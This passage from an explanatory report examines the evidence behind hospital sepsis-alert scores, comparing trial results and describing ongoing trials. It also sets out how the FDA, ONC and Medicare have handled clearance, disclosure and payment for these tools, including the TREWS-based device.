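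Setting doesn't explain much of the difference in results either. SCREEN and Stanford both tested ward alerts, with different results, and trials in emergency departments had both positive and null results. Sending the alert to a particular person may help, as at MetroHealth, but Stanford's crisis nurses were just as clearly responsible for responding. Stanford also required a bedside assessment, so requiring a response isn't enough on its own.

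The quality of existing care fits the results better. At Stanford most patients were already on antibiotics, and Colorado had been working on sepsis for a decade. MetroHealth's control patients waited a median of three hours, so there was more delay to reduce. Thailand is a partial exception, since half its control patients were treated within 50 minutes, but some still waited more than three hours. An alert probably helps most where many patients wait a long time, even if the median wait is short.

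Differences in sample size may matter as much as any of these factors. The Stanford and Colorado trials did not rule out a benefit as large as the one in SCREEN, so the "positive" and "null" trials may have found similar effects with different precision.

An alert can also help after staff have recognized sepsis. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* (2023) tested reminders for clinicians who had already confirmed that sepsis was likely. The hospital switched the reminders on and off every seven days, so assignment was more predictable than with true randomization. The trial's registry entry lists 3,269 patients. Reminders improved completion of the three-hour bundle, but the trial was too small to judge mortality. This result supports Duke's use of Sepsis Watch to track unfinished treatment.

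### Trials finished or under way

The University of Maryland is running a much larger trial, *UMMS Sepsis Early Prediction Score (SEPSys) and RESCUE Score Combined Clinical Trial* (NCT06779617). It began around the start of February 2026 and is meant to include 150,000 patients at eight hospitals. The ClinicalTrials.gov record, last updated in May 2026, lists two of the eight as recruiting. The researchers expect to finish collecting data on the main outcome in late 2027.

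The trial tests two scores, each shown to staff as a color-coded level from 1 to 4. SEPSys predicts sepsis within four hours, and RESCUE predicts deterioration from any cause. Hospital units introduce the scores in a random order, so at different times staff see neither score, one or both. This factorial design can show whether a sepsis score adds anything to a general deterioration score, which none of the completed trials tested.

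The trial's main outcome is the time from a rise in either score to the next measurement of vital signs, so it could settle whether showing staff a high score gets a patient checked sooner. It is less suited to showing whether patients benefit, because death is only one part of a secondary outcome that also includes cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive care transfers and rapid-response calls. A useful score could prevent deaths while increasing rapid-response calls, and the combined figure might hide the benefit.

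Two trials at Columbia University tested who should get the alert. *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* randomized 25,668 patients who met SIRS criteria to a pop-up for the nurse, a pop-up for the prescribing clinician, both or neither. It excluded patients already on sepsis treatment, which should prevent many of the redundant alerts seen at Stanford. *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients* used the same approach for inpatients. The registry lists both trials as completed.

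Patrick Lyons, who led the nine-hospital study of Epic's version 1, is planning a trial called *Hospital-Onset Sepsis Systematic Detection and Structured Interventions*. Staff can already see the score, and the trial will add a set response to high scores, which they currently lack. The trial had not begun recruiting when it was registered.

Das and Ahmed, in *Protocol for a multicenter, cluster-randomized, stepped-wedge, implementation trial*, plan to test sepsis screening by ambulance crews. They will measure time to antibiotics in patients with sepsis. To measure one downside of false alarms, they will also count the days of antibiotics given in the first week to patients who screened positive but did not have sepsis.

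## How much proof regulators and payers require

Hospitals have been using machine-learning sepsis scores since at least 2018, but the largest trial of one will not finish collecting its main data until late 2027. In the meantime, regulators and payers have had to decide what evidence to accept. They could ask a developer to show that its score is accurate on past records, that it is accurate in each hospital that installs it, or that patients do better when staff act on it.

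Accuracy on past records is the easiest evidence to produce, because the data already exist. The argument for requiring nothing more is that a score only informs a doctor, who still makes the decision. The main argument against is that Epic's documentation gave version 1 of its sepsis model an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but researchers at Michigan measured 0.63 on their own patients.

A local test need not be large to reveal such a gap. To measure a sensitivity of 60% to within 10 percentage points, a hospital needs about 90 sepsis cases, or roughly 3,000 visits if 3% involve sepsis. But a test of accuracy cannot show whether the alerts change patients' care.

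Proving benefit takes far more patients than proving accuracy. Suppose 10% of patients with sepsis die and an alert lowers that to 8.5%, the relative reduction estimated in the SCREEN trial. A trial that randomized individual patients would need about 12,000 patients with sepsis, drawn from nearly 400,000 visits, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals see about that many visits in a year, but a start-up or a rural hospital could not run such a trial. The result might not apply elsewhere either, since the benefit probably depends on how slow care was before. Still, a trial can detect effects that a test of accuracy cannot, such as the drop in deaths and the rise in *C. difficile* infections found in SCREEN.

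### The FDA's two routes and Sepsis ImmunoScore

The FDA has let companies market sepsis scores on evidence of accuracy. A company with a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device can file a De Novo request. If the FDA grants it, it creates a new device category and sets the requirements. Later companies can use the 510(k) route by showing that their product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. Neither route automatically requires a trial showing that patients benefit.

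The FDA authorized Sepsis ImmunoScore through the De Novo route in April 2024. Bhargava and colleagues had developed it on 2,366 patients. Its AUROC was 0.80 in an internal test group of 393 patients and 0.81 in an external group of 698. Those figures are lower than some for Epic's version 2, but the task was harder because every patient already had a suspected infection. The test groups therefore included none of the obviously well patients who raise the AUROC in studies of all emergency visits.

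A newer study by Bhargava's group, probably of the same product, again measured accuracy. *An artificial intelligence (AI) tool achieved high diagnostic accuracy* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the tool identified sepsis well in adults with suspected infection and predicted their clinical outcomes. Predicting outcomes is useful, but it doesn't show that using the tool improves them.

### The clearance of the TREWS-based device

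Bayesian Health applied for 510(k) clearance of its version of TREWS on March 6, 2025, and received it on April 30, 2026, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database entry (2026). The company named ImmunoScore as the existing device for comparison. Both products are meant to help clinicians judge the risk of sepsis within 24 hours, but only TREWS monitors patients continuously and covers patients who aren't suspected of having sepsis.

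The company's summary of the evidence, which the FDA published, concludes that these differences raise no new questions about safety and effectiveness. That is debatable because, unlike ImmunoScore, software that monitors everyone can raise false alarms about patients nobody was worried about.

The validation study covered 7,732 encounters with 7,298 adults at four hospitals. A computer program first set aside encounters that showed no signs of infection and related organ dysfunction. Physicians then reviewed the rest, without knowing how the program had classified them, and decided which patients had sepsis and when it began. They also checked a sample of the encounters set aside. This method avoids some of the problems with labels based on doctors' orders. It identified sepsis in 233 encounters (3.0%).

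| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Septic encounters flagged within the 24-hour window around onset | 185 of 233 (79.4%) | 74.2–84.6% |
| Non-septic encounters never flagged | 6,715 of 7,499 (89.5%) | 88.8–90.2% |
| Flags that were correct | 221 of 1,895 (11.7%) | 10.0–13.2% |

The first two results almost match the earlier hypothetical score, which had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The third is lower than that score's PPV of 20% because it is calculated per flag, and one patient can have several flags. Per encounter, the device flagged 185 septic patients in time and 784 patients without sepsis, for a PPV of about 19%. Staff would have to assess about five flagged patients for each one correctly flagged, or respond to eight or nine flags for each correct flag.

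A flag raised after sepsis began could count as correct if it came within the 24-hour window, so the 79.4% doesn't show how often the device was early. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* describes software that flags sepsis up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects it, but the FDA summary reports no lead times and doesn't compare the flags with the time clinicians first suspected sepsis.

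The device also missed one of its two preset criteria, which required the lower end of the 95% interval to exceed 80% for both septic and non-septic encounters. The non-septic result passed easily, but the lower end for septic encounters was 74.2%. To pass with 233 septic cases, the device would have had to flag about 198 in time, 13 more than it did.

According to the summary, the FDA based its decision on "the totality of device performance", including the accuracy of individual flags. The summary adds that sepsis was rarer in this study than among ImmunoScore's patients, whose doctors already suspected it. Lower prevalence helps explain why so few flags were correct, but it doesn't affect sensitivity, so it can't explain the missed criterion. A better defense, which the summary doesn't offer, would be that sepsis is harder to detect in patients nobody suspects of having it. The 510(k)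 route still allows such a decision, because the legal test is equivalence to another device, not a fixed pass mark.

The study found no statistically significant differences in performance by race, ethnicity, sex or age, but it had few septic patients to compare. In a group with 40 septic encounters, a sensitivity of 79% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The company has not validated the device in children, maternity patients, patients who had surgery in the past 90 minutes or trauma patients who are not yet stable.

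Bayesian Health must now follow a plan for monitoring the device's accuracy and investigating any decline. The FDA did not authorize a predetermined change control plan, which would have let the company make specified changes without a new application, so a major retraining of the model would probably need another FDA review. Hospitals can retrain Epic's version 2 on their own patients without one.

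### Why hospitals can use scores without FDA clearance

Epic supplied version 1 to hundreds of hospitals without FDA review. The legal basis for such exemptions is the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which removed some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

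1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from test instruments or monitors.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a clinician's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about it.
4. It lets the clinician review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the clinician does not rely mainly on the software.

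A record-system vendor can argue that a sepsis score meets all four conditions. The score uses charted vital signs and laboratory results, the doctor decides what to do, and the software can show which inputs raised the score. The FDA published draft guidance on how it would apply the conditions in 2017 and again in 2019. It published the first final version in September 2022, four years after Epic released version 1 of its sepsis score.

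Current guidance makes the vendor's argument hard to sustain. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a March 2026 presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), includes among its examples of medical devices software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a clinician. Such software fails the third condition because it gives a specific diagnosis or directive, and the fourth because the decision is urgent. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily, and expects it to be worse when a clinician has no time to consider other information.

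The FDA relaxed its position on other risk scores in 2026. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the new guidance drops a 2022 statement that any software giving a risk score for a specific disease would fail the third condition. The agency also said it would not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the other conditions. One example is a tool that predicts future heart attacks and strokes from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would still regulate the same tool if it predicted such an event in the next 24 hours. Sepsis scores usually predict over hours, so this exception is unlikely to cover them.

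A hospital might try to avoid the problem by displaying a score without an alert. The example in the guidance describes software that raises an alarm, so it is less clear how the guidance applies to a silent score, but the doctor's decision would be just as urgent. Prenosis sought FDA authorization for ImmunoScore even though the software sends no alerts.

FDA guidance states the agency's view of the law and is not binding. A vendor that disagrees can therefore keep supplying its model unless the FDA takes action against it. Action against a widely used model would disrupt many hospitals at once, which may make the agency reluctant to act. Bayesian Health spent almost 14 months in review and had to publish a missed criterion, while a competitor that never applies avoids both.

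### What developers must disclose

Another federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), required disclosure instead. It certifies electronic record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. From January 2025, developers of certified software had to give users 31 items of information, called "source attributes," about each of their predictive tools, including sepsis alerts. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the rule covered tools supplied as part of the certified software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main attributes: who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what data it learned from, how the developer had validated it, how well it performed, and how the developer would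 maintain it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

ONC has decided to abolish this "model card" requirement. It proposed the change in December 2025 in a rule known as HTI-5, which would also have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule of October 2026 removes only 14, and *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes it as significantly scaled back. It still removes the model cards, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* reports that the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, with some parts following on January 1, 2027, so in early December 2026 the old requirement had only weeks left.

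ONC's reasons for lighter requirements included a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC also argues that the change will give developers more time to work on hospitals' needs and bring more competitors into the market.

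The first reason has some merit. A card repeating Epic's own figures would not have shown how the model would perform at Michigan. But a card could have listed which patients the model was trained on and whether anyone outside the company had tested it, and a hospital needs those facts to plan its own test.

The FDA's guidance still recommends that software outside the device rules come with a plain-language account of its data, methods and validation results. This gives vendors claiming the exemption a reason to keep publishing that information, though a recommendation is weaker than the ONC rule. The FDA publishes summaries for the devices it clears, so the loss of the model cards matters most for models the FDA has never reviewed.

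### Medicare's add-on payment

Medicare normally pays a hospital a fixed amount for each inpatient stay, based mainly on the diagnosis and treatment. It can pay extra for costly new technologies for two to three years. Since October 1, 2026, hospitals have been able to claim up to $61.84 per case for using the TREWS-based device, according to HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a health care finance association's summary of the payment rule.

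Medicare's add-on payment is 65% of the technology's cost or of the amount by which the whole case costs more than the standard payment, whichever is less. The maximum of $61.84 therefore corresponds to a technology cost of about $95 per patient. If a stay cost the hospital only $50 more than the standard payment, the add-on would be $32.50, and if it cost no more than the standard payment, there would be no add-on. A hospital with 10,000 cases that qualified for the full amount would receive $618,400.

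Bayesian Health did not have to show that its sepsis device improves care, because the device was in the FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program, which gives priority to devices that may treat or diagnose serious conditions more effectively. It received that designation in 2023, according to Healthcare Dive. Without the designation, a new technology usually has to offer a "substantial clinical improvement" over existing ones. A diagnostic tool can meet that standard by showing that it improves outcomes, or that it detects a condition earlier than existing methods can and that earlier detection changes how doctors manage the patient. Bayesian Health's device still had to meet Medicare's cost test and obtain FDA authorization by May 1, 2026. The FDA cleared it one day before the deadline.

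Most commenters supported the proposed payment, but some raised concerns about the device's performance or argued that such software was an ordinary operating cost. Medicare replied that the device was exempt from proving clinical improvement, so the payment does not show that Medicare found the Johns Hopkins mortality results convincing.

Medicare is repealing the exemption, starting with applications for fiscal year 2028, despite objections from the American College of Cardiology (ACC) and others, according to the ACC's *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026). To qualify for the payment, a new sepsis score would then generally have to show substantial clinical improvement, though Medicare accepts evidence other than randomized trials, including unpublished studies.

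From fiscal year 2030, Medicare will also count readmissions within 30 days of a sepsis stay toward the penalties it imposes on hospitals, whatever tools they use, according to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). This gives hospitals a reason to care whether an alert works. But diagnosing sepsis in more patients with mild illness could also lower the readmission rate, unless the adjustment for patients' risk fully accounts for the change.

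### How many hospitals test their own models

None of these rules requires a hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a 2023 national survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their record system. Among the hospitals using models, 61% said they had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% said they had checked for bias.

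The survey covered all kinds of predictive models, so the figures for sepsis scores could be higher or lower. Hospitals also reported their own practices, and "checked" could mean anything from a silent trial lasting months to a quick look at a few weeks of alerts.

Hospitals were more likely to test locally if they built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. A small independent hospital is therefore less likely to have tested its score and more likely to depend on the vendor's figures. Vendors will soon no longer have to disclose those figures under the certification rules. If a small hospital had the same 0.9% sepsis rate as Mass General Brigham's critical access hospitals, it would need about 10,000 visits to collect 90 cases for a test.
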